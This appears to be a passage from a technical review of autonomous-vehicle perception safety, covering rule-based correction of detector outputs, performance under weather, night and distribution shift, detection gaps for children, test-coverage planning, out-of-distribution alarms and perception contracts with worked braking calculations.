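The layer can make a correct output false. One of the package's own examples has four labels (traffic light, red, yellow and green), and its first rule requires every traffic light to have at least one of the three colours. During a power cut, a network might correctly detect a traffic light with no colour, but the layer would then have to add a colour or remove the traffic light.

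### The ROAD-R challenge

In 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest with two tasks. One was to train a good model with only part of the labels, and the other was to build a system whose predictions comply with the rules (NeurIPS, *ROAD-R 2023*, 2023). According to the entrants' guide, *Getting Started*, the second task accepted only label sets that obeyed every rule. The organisers ranked entries by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number.

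*MOD-CL* (Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that combined a YOLOv8 detector, a penalty and the MaxHS solver. The detector kept only boxes with a sufficiently confident agent label, so the solver never received a blank box. The team applied the penalty only where at least one label scored above 0.5. Penalising blank boxes for having no agent could have taught the detector to report objects everywhere.

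The penalty raised precision from 0.68 to 0.71 and recall from 0.44 to 0.54. The F1 score was 0.61, against 0.40 for the organisers' baseline. Every label set satisfied all 243 rules, yet 29% of what the system reported was wrong, and it missed 46% of what it should have found.

In the task with fewer labels, the choice of detector affected accuracy far more than the rules did. Changing the detector raised frame mAP from 18% to 26.3%, and two extra networks trained with the rules added 0.3 points.

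### Newer methods

Researchers have since tried to improve both the penalty and the correction. Fuzzy logic scores each rule separately, but the exact probability that an output obeys all the rules is the sum of the probabilities of all the label sets the rules allow. For the light with red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, the allowed sets are neither colour (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08), red alone (0.32) and green alone (0.12), which add up to 0.52. The product formula gives the same result for one rule, but the results differ for many rules that share labels.

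The exact sum takes a lot of computation for a long list of rules, so some programs count only part of the admissible sets. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), an article by the developers of a 2025 method, warns that such shortcuts can even reverse the direction of a training step, which could make violations more likely. Their method limits the error by calculating lower and upper bounds on the sum. They tested it on networks of probabilities, not on video.

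Buleshnyi and colleagues used thousands of artificial examples, each with 15 labels, to compare ways of enforcing rules. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network that did not use the rules. An example counted as correct only if all 15 labels were right.

| Rules per label | CCN+ layer | Solver (fewest flips) | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
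| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

The comparison gives the solver an advantage. When an artificial example broke the rules, the program that created it replaced its labels with the nearest set that obeyed them, which is the same change the solver makes to a network's output. This may be why the fewest-flips policy did well here, although it had lowered every score on ROAD-R.

The sequential model never received the rules, but it can learn from examples that a red light is not also green, because it predicts the labels one at a time and takes the earlier ones into account. With two rules per label, it broke the rules in 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary network. With four rules per label, it broke none in the test. This does not guarantee that it will always obey the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver to catch any remaining violations.

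Other researchers have the system report a set of possible answers, using a method called conformal prediction. The set includes the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, but only if the new data resemble the data used to set up the method. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) combines conformal prediction with logical rules. When a traffic light's colour is unclear, a planner could receive "red or green, but not both" and slow down, whereas MaxSAT correction has to choose one colour.

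### From an admissible output to a safe one

An argument that correction makes a video model safe to use would need three premises:

1. Every output obeys the rules.
2. The rules capture everything that matters for safety.
3. An output that obeys the rules is safe to act on.

MaxSAT correction and constraint layers are mathematically proven to make every output obey the rules, but a training penalty is not. Such a proof covers every possible image, including those nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing could do.

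The proof covers the output only at the point of correction, and later software can break the rule again. Correction leaves the rejected "green" label with a score of 0.499, so a planner that uses a threshold of 0.4 will again receive both colours. Tracking can also break the rule when it averages scores across frames. If a light scores 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green in one frame, and the reverse in the next, each frame obeys the rule. But both averages are 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.4 the tube is labelled both red and green. The vehicle therefore has to apply the correction last or repeat it after these steps.

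The software may also contain bugs. In *MaxSAT Fuzzing*, Paxian and Biere found bugs in MaxSAT solvers by testing them with automatically generated problems. This risk is manageable because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A short, separate program can check every corrected label set against the 243 rules and flag any that break one.

Nobody has proved that the rules capture what matters. The ROAD-R list allows a car to turn left and right at once, and it forbids a cyclist from braking. A missing rule lets false outputs through, but a false rule does more harm when software enforces it. If a model correctly reports a braking cyclist, the software has to remove "braking" or "cyclist", so the planner loses correct information it would otherwise have received.

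An admissible output is not always safe to act on. An output that reports a red light as green or omits a cyclist still obeys the rules, and the contest entry shows how common such errors can be. To support a weaker claim about safety, developers would need evidence of the model's accuracy and of how the vehicle responds to its errors, and the rules provide little evidence of either.

Defenders of the approach can accept all this, because they need only claim that obeying the rules is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. The CCN+ paper notes that compliance with requirements is normally "a necessary condition for standard software deployment" and argues that neural networks should not be exempt. If a model describes a traffic light as both red and green, engineers know the description is wrong, and they should not let a vehicle act on it when a millisecond of computing can prevent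 the error.

Correction also makes the planner easier to test, because its developers need to consider only the five million admissible label sets for a box. Without correction, the planner might receive any of 2.2 trillion sets, and the developers would have to make sure that none of the contradictory ones triggers dangerous behaviour.

This is a good reason to keep contradictions out of the planner's input, but not to discard them. A high score for both red and green is a sign that the model is unsure about the light, and a cautious planner could respond by slowing down. After the correction, the planner can't distinguish that light from any other red or green one. The vehicle should therefore keep the original scores and tell the planner when it has corrected them and by how much. Engineers could also collect these cases to find where the model needs more training.

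A model that needs few corrections may still perform badly, because its labels can be wrong without breaking any rule. This is most likely in conditions the model was not trained for. A model trained in summer might mislabel half of the road users on a snow-covered street, and the correction software would still return label sets that obey every rule.

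## Tests under changed conditions and unfamiliar scenes

A snow-covered street, a new city, a dirty lens or an unusual coat can cause distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. To measure the effect, researchers change one condition and compare the model's scores, but it is hard to keep everything else the same.

### From Oxford to America and back

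Khan and colleagues trained one type of video model on the Oxford videos, on ROAD-Waymo and on both together, then tested each version in both places. The table gives frame mean average precision (mAP) in per cent:

| Training videos | Agents, Oxford test | Agents, ROAD-Waymo test | Actions, Oxford test | Actions, ROAD-Waymo test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 24.12 | 5.25 | 15.92 | 3.50 |
| ROAD-Waymo | 11.76 | 15.42 | 3.94 | 13.00 |
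| Both | 26.00 | 16.62 | 15.82 | 13.39 |

The Oxford model scored 24.12% for agents on Oxford videos and 5.25% on American ones. This drop overstates the effect of the change in location, because the American videos are more crowded and therefore harder. Even a model trained on them scored only 15.42%. The fair comparison is between models tested on the same videos. On the American videos, the Oxford model scored about two thirds lower than the American model. On the Oxford videos, the American model scored 11.76%, about half the Oxford model's score.

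Khan and colleagues conclude that the severe drop occurs only in the move from Oxford to America. That is true for agents but not for actions, where each model scored about three quarters lower than the local model.

The two datasets differ in more than country. ROAD-Waymo has seven times as many labelled boxes. It also includes small vehicles and emergency vehicles, which never appear in the Oxford data, so a model trained only on that data cannot learn to recognise them.

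Khan and colleagues also tried to adapt the Oxford model using unlabelled American videos. Their method trains the network to produce internal features that don't reveal which country a frame comes from. The adapted model's scores stayed close to the original's. Training on labelled videos from both places gave the best agent scores in both, so a company entering a new country should expect to label local video and repeat its tests.

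The figures for individual American cities should be read with caution. The ROAD-Waymo model's mAP for agents was 4.43% in Phoenix, 9.18% in San Francisco and 1.21% elsewhere, yet 15.42% on all the test videos together. A combined mAP need not equal the average of its parts, but it is odd for it to be so far above all of them. Classes missing from a city's videos may have been counted as zero. Comparing models within one city is safer. In San Francisco, a model trained in Phoenix scored 5.75%, against 10.35% for one trained locally.

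### Rain, fog, snow and night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. They then tested the detectors on ACDC, a dataset of driving in bad weather and at night. YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, had these average precisions:

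| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of cars, buses, trucks and people | 68% | 69% | 52% | 52% | 32% |
| People only | 64% | 57% | 49% | 58% | 42% |

In fog, the score for people fell by a tenth, but the mean did not fall because the score for buses rose. The fog images contained only 23 buses, so this mean is unreliable. The mean for night is also unreliable, because it includes a 91% fall for trucks that is based on only 22 trucks. The 35% fall for people at night is based on 829 people.

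At night, the detector's recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision barely changed, at about 75%. Its detections were about as likely to be correct as before, but it missed many more people. A vehicle that monitored only the quality of the reported boxes would not detect the drop in recall.

Changing the dataset also changed the streets, cameras and traffic, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weather. Clear-weather images from the ACDC streets would have been a better baseline. Differences in traffic can also make bad weather look harmless. *SAMFusion* (2025), which describes a detector that combines several sensors, attributes some of the detector's good results in snow and fog to those images containing fewer road users.

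Weather also affects the choice of confidence threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used conformal risk control, a method that sets the threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget. Their budget was 20%. With n images for setting the threshold, the average share missed in those images has to satisfy:

n / (n + 1) × share missed + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

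With 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2%. The remaining 0.8 points allow for the small sample.

With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds set on night images brought misses back within the allowed limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The team used a general-purpose detector without retraining it on driving images, so a specialised one might do better. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only for images like those used to set it up, so the vehicle would have to detect which conditions it is in. The team's camera-based weather estimators could not separate fog from other conditions.

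Both studies test how well models draw boxes around objects. Mahin and colleagues' four object classes leave out cyclists and traffic lights. Neither study tests whether a model can still recognise an arm signal in rain or the colour of a traffic light in glare.

### Reflective clothing and hidden legs

On a test track, researchers can change one condition and leave the rest alone. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three production cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The researchers, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Mazda reduced its speed before impact by these amounts, on average, with its headlights on low beam:

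| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers to recognise a moving person, but neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed down at all in tests with these strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the systems are designed to recognise. They also point out that road workers wear clothing with similar features.

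Across all three cars, 59% of the 167 trials ended in a collision. The Subaru hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The trials tested each car's whole driver-assistance system, and two of the three systems also use radar, so the results do not measure a video model alone.

*AAA*, an AASHTO Journal article on tests by the American motoring organisation, reports that such systems avoided 60% of night-time pedestrian impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. But high-visibility clothing still had mixed effects, improving avoidance in some cases and causing a complete loss of detection in others.

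Parked cars often hide a pedestrian's legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, and compared miss rates when joints such as ankles and knees were visible and when they were hidden. The average miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a joint in the lower body was hidden, compared with 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head. Someone with hidden ankles often has hidden knees too, so these figures do not give the separate effect of each joint.

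The detectors' miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people with straight legs close together, typically those standing still, than for people in a walking pose. It was higher for people seen from the side, as someone crossing the road usually is, than for those facing the car (by 3.0 points) or facing away (by 6.3 points).

### Children, adults and skin tone

An average miss rate can hide a much higher risk for some groups. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets in which annotators had marked each person as a child or an adult. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night, they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults.

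| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The detectors that missed the fewest adults had some of the largest ratios of child to adult miss rates. Better average performance therefore lowered the risk for children but raised it relative to the risk for adults. The test set had only 591 children among more than 20,000 people, so a developer who looked at the overall miss rate would barely notice the difference.

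Li and colleagues suggest that size is a cause, since children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. The gap is no less dangerous for that, because the car must stop for a child 20 metres away just as it must for an adult. Comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height would show whether size explains the whole gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues made a similar check for posture by repeating their tests on larger boxes only, and the differences remained.

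*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* reported this gap in 2019, when all 24 methods it tested missed children more often than adults. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested date from 2021 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, still describes the performance of common detectors on children as limited and notes that the usual datasets have no age labels. The YOLOv12 results on posture show that a recent detector can still detect some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others, but they don't separate children from adults. The gap between children and adults has probably persisted, but a developer would have to measure its size for each new model.

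The evidence on skin tone is weaker. In *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (August 2023), King's College London publicised a racial gap from an early version of Li and colleagues' study. The final version reports average miss rates of 29.7% for people with darker skin and 30.2% for people with lighter skin, which is not a significant difference. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. Only one dataset had skin-tone labels, with 789 people in the darker group, so the study could have missed a gap in particular conditions.

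In a simulator, testers can change a person's skin tone while keeping the clothes, pose and light the same, which they cannot do with street photographs. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) combines real images with simulated scenes in darkness and fog. Its results indicate that distance, the severity of the weather and the mix of people in a scene all affect detection, so a gap in detection between groups measured in one setting may not apply in another.

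### Splitting the ODD into combinations

In Kidd and Spivey's experiment, brighter street lighting helped the Mazda greatly when the dummy wore black but not at all when it wore reflective strips. Tests that vary one factor at a time can miss such effects. Situation coverage is a way to plan tests of combinations. Engineers list the factors that could matter within the operational design domain (ODD), divide each into a few states, and record which combinations they have tested. Kidd and Spivey tested all 24 combinations of two crossing directions, three light levels and four outfits.

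The grid for a pedestrian detector could look like this:

| Factor | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night | 4 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Hidden part of the body | None, legs, more than half | 3 |
| Clothing | Dark, light, reflective | 3 |
| Age | Child, adult | 2 |
| Lens | Clean, dirty | 2 |

The test grid has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations of conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in less than 1% of encounters in one combination, testers need 299 independent encounters without a failure. Testing every combination to this standard would take 172,224 encounters. If the engineers also divided vehicle speed into three ranges, the total would rise to 516,672.

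Engineers can reduce the work by covering every pair of states instead of every combination. Sixteen well-chosen tests are enough for this grid. One would include fog with a child, for example, and another fog with a dirty lens. But light, weather and the hidden part of the body alone form 48 combinations, and 16 tests can cover at most 16 of them. The tests could easily miss a failure that occurs only when rain, an unlit street and hidden legs coincide.

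Testers must also decide how many tests to run for each combination of conditions. If they test in proportion to how often each combination occurs on real roads, rare ones get almost no tests. If they test every combination equally, they have to weight the results by those frequencies to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of encounters by day and 2% at night, and a tenth of encounters happen at night. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, but an equal number of day and night tests would give an unweighted rate of 1.05%. The weighted rate measures the fleet's overall risk, but it doesn't show how much more often the model fails at night.

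*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) presents grids for faults that degrade a camera's images. One grid covers problems that arise in use, such as scratches, dirt and a camera knocked out of place. Its six factors give 144 combinations. The team removed 36 that it considered impossible, leaving 108. A rule that an impact always displaces the camera would explain the reduction, because it eliminates a quarter of the combinations.

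The other four grids, for manufacturing differences, ageing, the environment and interference from other systems, have 72, 36, 12 and 24 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues keep the five grids separate. Crossing them would produce 80.6 million combinations, even before adding weather or pedestrians. The team links each combination to a performance requirement. For example, a detector must find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead despite a given level of scratches. They leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work.

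To fill such a grid from recorded driving, testers need labels for the conditions in every image. Gannamaneni (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*, notes that these labels are hard to obtain and examines whether CLIP, a network that matches images with text, could supply them. Li and colleagues' human annotators could not tell whether it was raining in 1,856 of 5,933 images.

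### Recognising unfamiliar input on the road

Developers can also equip a vehicle with out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether its current input resembles the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that the training data and the ODD have different boundaries. In a car designed for Europe, the detector should react to a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the ODD, and also to a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD but may have too few examples in the training data for the model to learn it.

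Several signs can indicate that an input is unfamiliar:

| Method | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | The model gives no class a high probability |
| Energy | The model's raw class scores are low overall |
| Distance or density | The input's features lie far from those of the training data |
| Reconstruction error | A network trained to reproduce familiar images reproduces this one badly |

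The class probability can be misleading because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the raw scores 4, 1 and 1 for one image, and 10, 7 and 7 for another. The first class gets a probability of 91% both times. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, which is −4.1 for the first image and −10.1 for the second. Familiar images tend to have lower energy, so the first image would count as less familiar by this measure.

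Like the expert rules, methods that score individual boxes cannot reveal a pedestrian the model has missed, so the check has to cover the whole image. A video model also needs checks on whole sequences, since each frame of an unusual manoeuvre may look ordinary. Hodge and colleagues note that most of the techniques they review do not account for changes over time.

Researchers score out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors by their true positive rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of familiar inputs they flag by mistake. Hodge and colleagues recommend requiring a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

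A false positive rate that looks good in a research paper may be far too high for a car. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In an average hour it would flag about three unfamiliar frames and 1,800 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be correct. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce three or four false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove brief errors, but a harmless new billboard could stay in view for seconds and still trigger an alarm.

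A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input. YOLO11m had never trained on snow, yet it detected cars in the snow images as well as in the clear ones. Conversely, a model may fail on a familiar scene because it has not learned it properly, and a comparison with the training data would not flag that scene. Developers therefore have to test how many of the model's dangerous errors the detector catches, as well as how many unusual images it flags.

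### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues list human intervention and a safe fallback as possible responses to an alarm. For a moving vehicle, the right response depends on how long the alarm lasts and what the other sensors detect. Slowing down is often a sensible first step. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 10 metres from 30 km/h. The lower speed also gives the video model more frames in which to find a pedestrian.

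The vehicle could also rely more on lidar and radar, although neither can detect the colour of a traffic light. In *SAMFusion*'s tests, existing methods that combine a camera with lidar did much worse in snow and fog than in clear weather. If the alarm continues, the vehicle could ask remote staff for help, hand over to a fallback user if it has one, or pull over. Stopping in a live lane or braking hard for every alarm could cause a rear-end collision, so the fallback response also needs a safety analysis.

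### From tested conditions to the whole ODD

A developer who has tested a sample of conditions may want to claim that the model is safe throughout the ODD. This requires the model to perform predictably between the tested conditions, which the Mazda's results show is hard to assume. With the dummy in black, the car reduced its speed by an average of 31% at 10 lux and 84% at 20 lux. These two figures don't show how it would respond at 15 lux. Developers could test more light levels, but each one makes the grid larger.

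The claim also requires a complete list of factors. Shahbeigi and colleagues' list leaves out reflections that create ghost images of objects. It also leaves out faults that only drop frames or change the frame rate, because these do not alter the content of an image. Omitting these faults is reasonable for a detector that processes single images, but a video model could misread a flashing indicator if frames are missing.

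Random sampling on real roads offers some protection against an incomplete list of test conditions, because it can turn up conditions that nobody thought of. It also allows a rough estimate of how often new kinds of situation will appear. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once in the random sample, divided by the total number of encounters. If testers record 20,000 encounters and see 40 kinds of situation exactly once, about one encounter in 500 will be of a new kind. If the model failed in one in 20 of these, they alone would cause one failure per 10,000 encounters, which is the entire rate allowed in the earlier example of a target for missed pedestrians.

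This estimate depends on how finely the testers divide situations into kinds, and it applies only to the places and seasons they sampled. It can support a claim about how often a vehicle will meet something new, but not about how the model will respond. A company can reduce the uncertainty by narrowing the ODD, for example to exclude snow or unlit streets, but it cannot exclude children or reflective clothing, because both can appear on any street where the vehicle operates.

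## How perception errors change what the vehicle does

A video model will sometimes miss a child or misjudge a distance, no matter how narrow its operational design domain (ODD) is. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how the rest of the vehicle responds. Safety-weighted scores estimate the danger of a miss from distance and speed, without running the planner. Researchers account for the planner by inserting perception errors into a simulated vehicle and recording what it does, or by trying to prove that the vehicle stays safe while the errors stay below a limit.

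### The same miss at two speeds

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a simple braking controller that calculates the deceleration the car needs to stop short of each object in its path and responds to the largest value. The car keeps its speed when that value is below 1 metre per second squared, slows down when it is at least 1 but below 3.5, and brakes hard when it is 3.5 or more.

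Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs a deceleration of v² / 2d to stop within a distance d. If the video model misses a pedestrian standing 60 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h drives on when it should be slowing at 1.6 m/s². At 30 km/h the car needs only 0.6 m/s² and would have kept its speed even if the model had detected the pedestrian. The miss also makes no difference, for the moment, if the car is travelling at 50 km/h and already slowing for a stationary van 40 metres ahead. But if the pedestrian is only 20 metres ahead, the car needs 4.8 m/s², and because of the miss it brakes gently for the van instead of braking hard for the pedestrian.

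Pham Cong and colleagues use this dependence to decide which parts of an image to examine closely. Their program places a hypothetical object at points on a grid ahead of the car and checks where the object would change the planner's action. It then runs the detector at high resolution only on those areas and on the detections that justify the current action. On three sets of recorded drives, a coarse detector led to the same action as a high-resolution one in 79% to 93% of frames. Most frames required no braking, so this agreement is weak evidence about the dangerous ones. The coarse detector missed some pedestrians and cyclists who required braking, and the program found only 24% to 45% of them.

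The team also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model's output controls the vehicle and so affects what happens next. They ran each of 155 routes three times in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Examining the whole image at high resolution led to 4.0 unnecessary hard-braking events per run, compared with 3.1 for the selective method. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.1% of runs with the whole-image method and 0.4% with the selective method, or only about five runs and two runs.

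### How long an error lasts

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) altered the list of objects that a simulated car's perception system passed to its emergency brake and cruise control. The car used lidar, but these controllers received only positions and speeds, so the same error from a camera would have the same effect.

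In highway runs without inserted errors, the car never crashed. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Overestimating distance by 20% delayed braking by 0.5 seconds.

False objects needed even less time to have an effect. They triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in nearly three quarters of these cases the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The exact figures may be unreliable because some of the reported results conflict. Ganiuly and colleagues report emergency braking in some normal runs, with the trigger set at 1.2 seconds before impact, but also that the time to impact never fell below 1.6 seconds.

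One remedy is to wait for several detections before braking, but this delays braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency brake that requires confirmation over consecutive scans. In simulated crossings, it braked unnecessarily in 1.1% of harmless trials but failed to brake in 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. When the danger was a braking vehicle ahead, it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. A pedestrian is narrow and may register as urgent only when very close, which leaves little time for confirmation.

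### Six kinds of error at a junction

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of error in one experiment. The researchers simulated an automated car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights, while five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The automated car's controller predicts when the junction will be empty and adjusts the car's speed to arrive then. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 in which a program could also alter the list of detected cars before the controller received it.

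The table compares the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) with the odds in the ordinary runs:

| Error | What the controller received | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car was absent | 5.2 |
| Blind region | Cars within a strip 40° to 60° wide were absent | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | Positions were rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| False detection | A car that did not exist was present | 2.2 |
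| Delay | The data were 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 |
| Distance drift | Distances to the junction were wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 (not significant) |

Nascimento and colleagues count a wrong class, such as a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, as a false detection. But all the road users in the experiment were cars, so it could not test what happens when a planner predicts that a pedestrian will move like a cyclist.

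Within each kind of error, the effects varied widely around the average. Missing or inventing the first car in the stream multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.1, while doing the same to the third car reduced them to about a quarter. Rotating positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, and one of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout and timing of this junction, so the ranking might change at another.

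The persistence experiments used error probabilities between 1% and 50%. For intermittent errors, the program made a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds. For permanent errors, it made one draw at the start, so the error either lasted the whole run or never occurred. Both types were therefore present for the same share of the time on average, about 18%. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and permanent errors by 3.9, which supports the earlier point about correlated misses.

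The figure for the permanent group also understates how dangerous a lasting error is, because more than four fifths of the group's runs contained no error. The published statistics imply that about 1.3% of ordinary runs ended in a collision. If the error-free runs in the permanent group had the same rate, about one in five runs with a lasting error must have ended in a collision.

Another result casts doubt on the comparison with ordinary runs. The closest distance to another car averaged 8.6 metres in ordinary runs and 1.7 metres less in the permanent group. Even if every run with an error had ended at zero distance, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres. The two groups must have differed in some other way, so comparisons between kinds of error are more reliable than comparisons with ordinary runs.

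### Tests with pedestrians, and a model that sees but does not stop

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) used a hazard analysis to create CARLA scenarios with more vulnerable road users. In these scenarios, an adult crosses the road, a child runs out from between vehicles, or a cyclist rides across the car's path. The researchers varied two speeds, an angle, a distance and a time of appearance, and reported 100% coverage for about 1,000 scenarios. That score only requires each value to appear once, so nine well-chosen scenarios could achieve it. The five factors have 15,120 possible combinations, and 1,000 scenarios cover at most 7% of them. The researchers also reported testing 87% of the combinations they considered critical, which is a more informative measure than the coverage score.

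A separate emergency brake can catch some of a planner's failures. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a closed-loop contest entry in which adding such a brake to the driving model reduced the share of runs with a collision from 25.7% to 9.3%. In some of the remaining collisions, the obstacle stayed outside the narrow corridor that the brake checks until just before impact. A wider corridor would have caught most of these obstacles earlier but also caused more false braking.

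A vehicle can also fail to brake even when its network has detected the danger. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, an end-to-end model that plans a path from camera images and the car's recent motion. The researchers stopped the vehicle ahead in 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed a little but hit the vehicle in 13 of them.

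In a separate set of simulated scenes, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal features whether an obstacle was present. But the planned distance depended far more on the car's recent speed than on the camera images. On a set of unusual driving situations, removing the motion history changed the planned distance about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. When the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, without retraining the network, the car avoided the stopped vehicle in all 24 of the earlier scenes. Developers who tested only whether the network could recognise the obstacle would have missed its failure to avoid it.

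### A limit on error and a proof

A perception contract is a bound on perception error within which engineers can prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe. It covers a whole range of errors at once, whereas a simulation tests one set at a time. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) formally defines the term. The table applies the parts of that definition to a car approaching a stationary pedestrian at 50 km/h, with the 0.5-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking rate used earlier.

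| Part | General form | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| State | x, the true situation | The true distance d and the speed |
| Estimate | y = h(x, e), the model's output in environment e | A distance estimate, ten times a second |
| Allowed error set | M(x), all the estimates the contract permits | Anything from 0.9d to 1.1d |
| Controller | g(y), the command it gives | Brake to a stop once an estimate is 27 metres or less |
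| Safe set | R, states from which the car can still avoid harm | At least 23 metres away, or already braking in time |

The contract has two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the model's estimate lies in M(x) for every state x in R and every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that if the car is in a state x in R and receives any estimate in M(x), the controller's command keeps it in R. If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it is still in R after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step.

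In the example, the car needs 23 metres to stop and travels 1.4 metres between frames, so the last frame before the 23-metre point shows the pedestrian less than 24.4 metres away. The largest estimate the contract allows at that distance is 1.1 × 24.4 = 26.8 metres. This is below the 27-metre braking threshold, so the controller must have started braking by then, and the car stops in time. The drawback is that an estimate 10% too short makes the car brake from 30 metres, 7 metres earlier than necessary.

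The proof fails if the error exceeds the bound. If the model overestimates distance by 30%, the car starts to brake at about 21 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. A missed detection also breaks the contract, because the model gives no estimate. Engineers can allow for misses by making the car brake earlier. To tolerate three missed frames in a row, they would have to raise the braking threshold from 27 to 31.5 metres. The video model must then miss no more than three frames in a row, a requirement that follows directly from the braking calculation.

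### Correcting an estimate while driving

Miao and colleagues used a contract to correct a learned system in the CARLA simulator. The car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane, using one network to find the vehicle and another to find the lane markings. The true state is unknown on the road, so their method finds the set of true states that could have produced the estimate and acts as if the most dangerous one were true. For example, if an estimate of 30 metres could come from any true distance between 24 and 34 metres, the controller assumes 24.

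The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car stayed safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real networks it stayed safe only in the nine with clear weather and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to complete them by an average of 2.8%.

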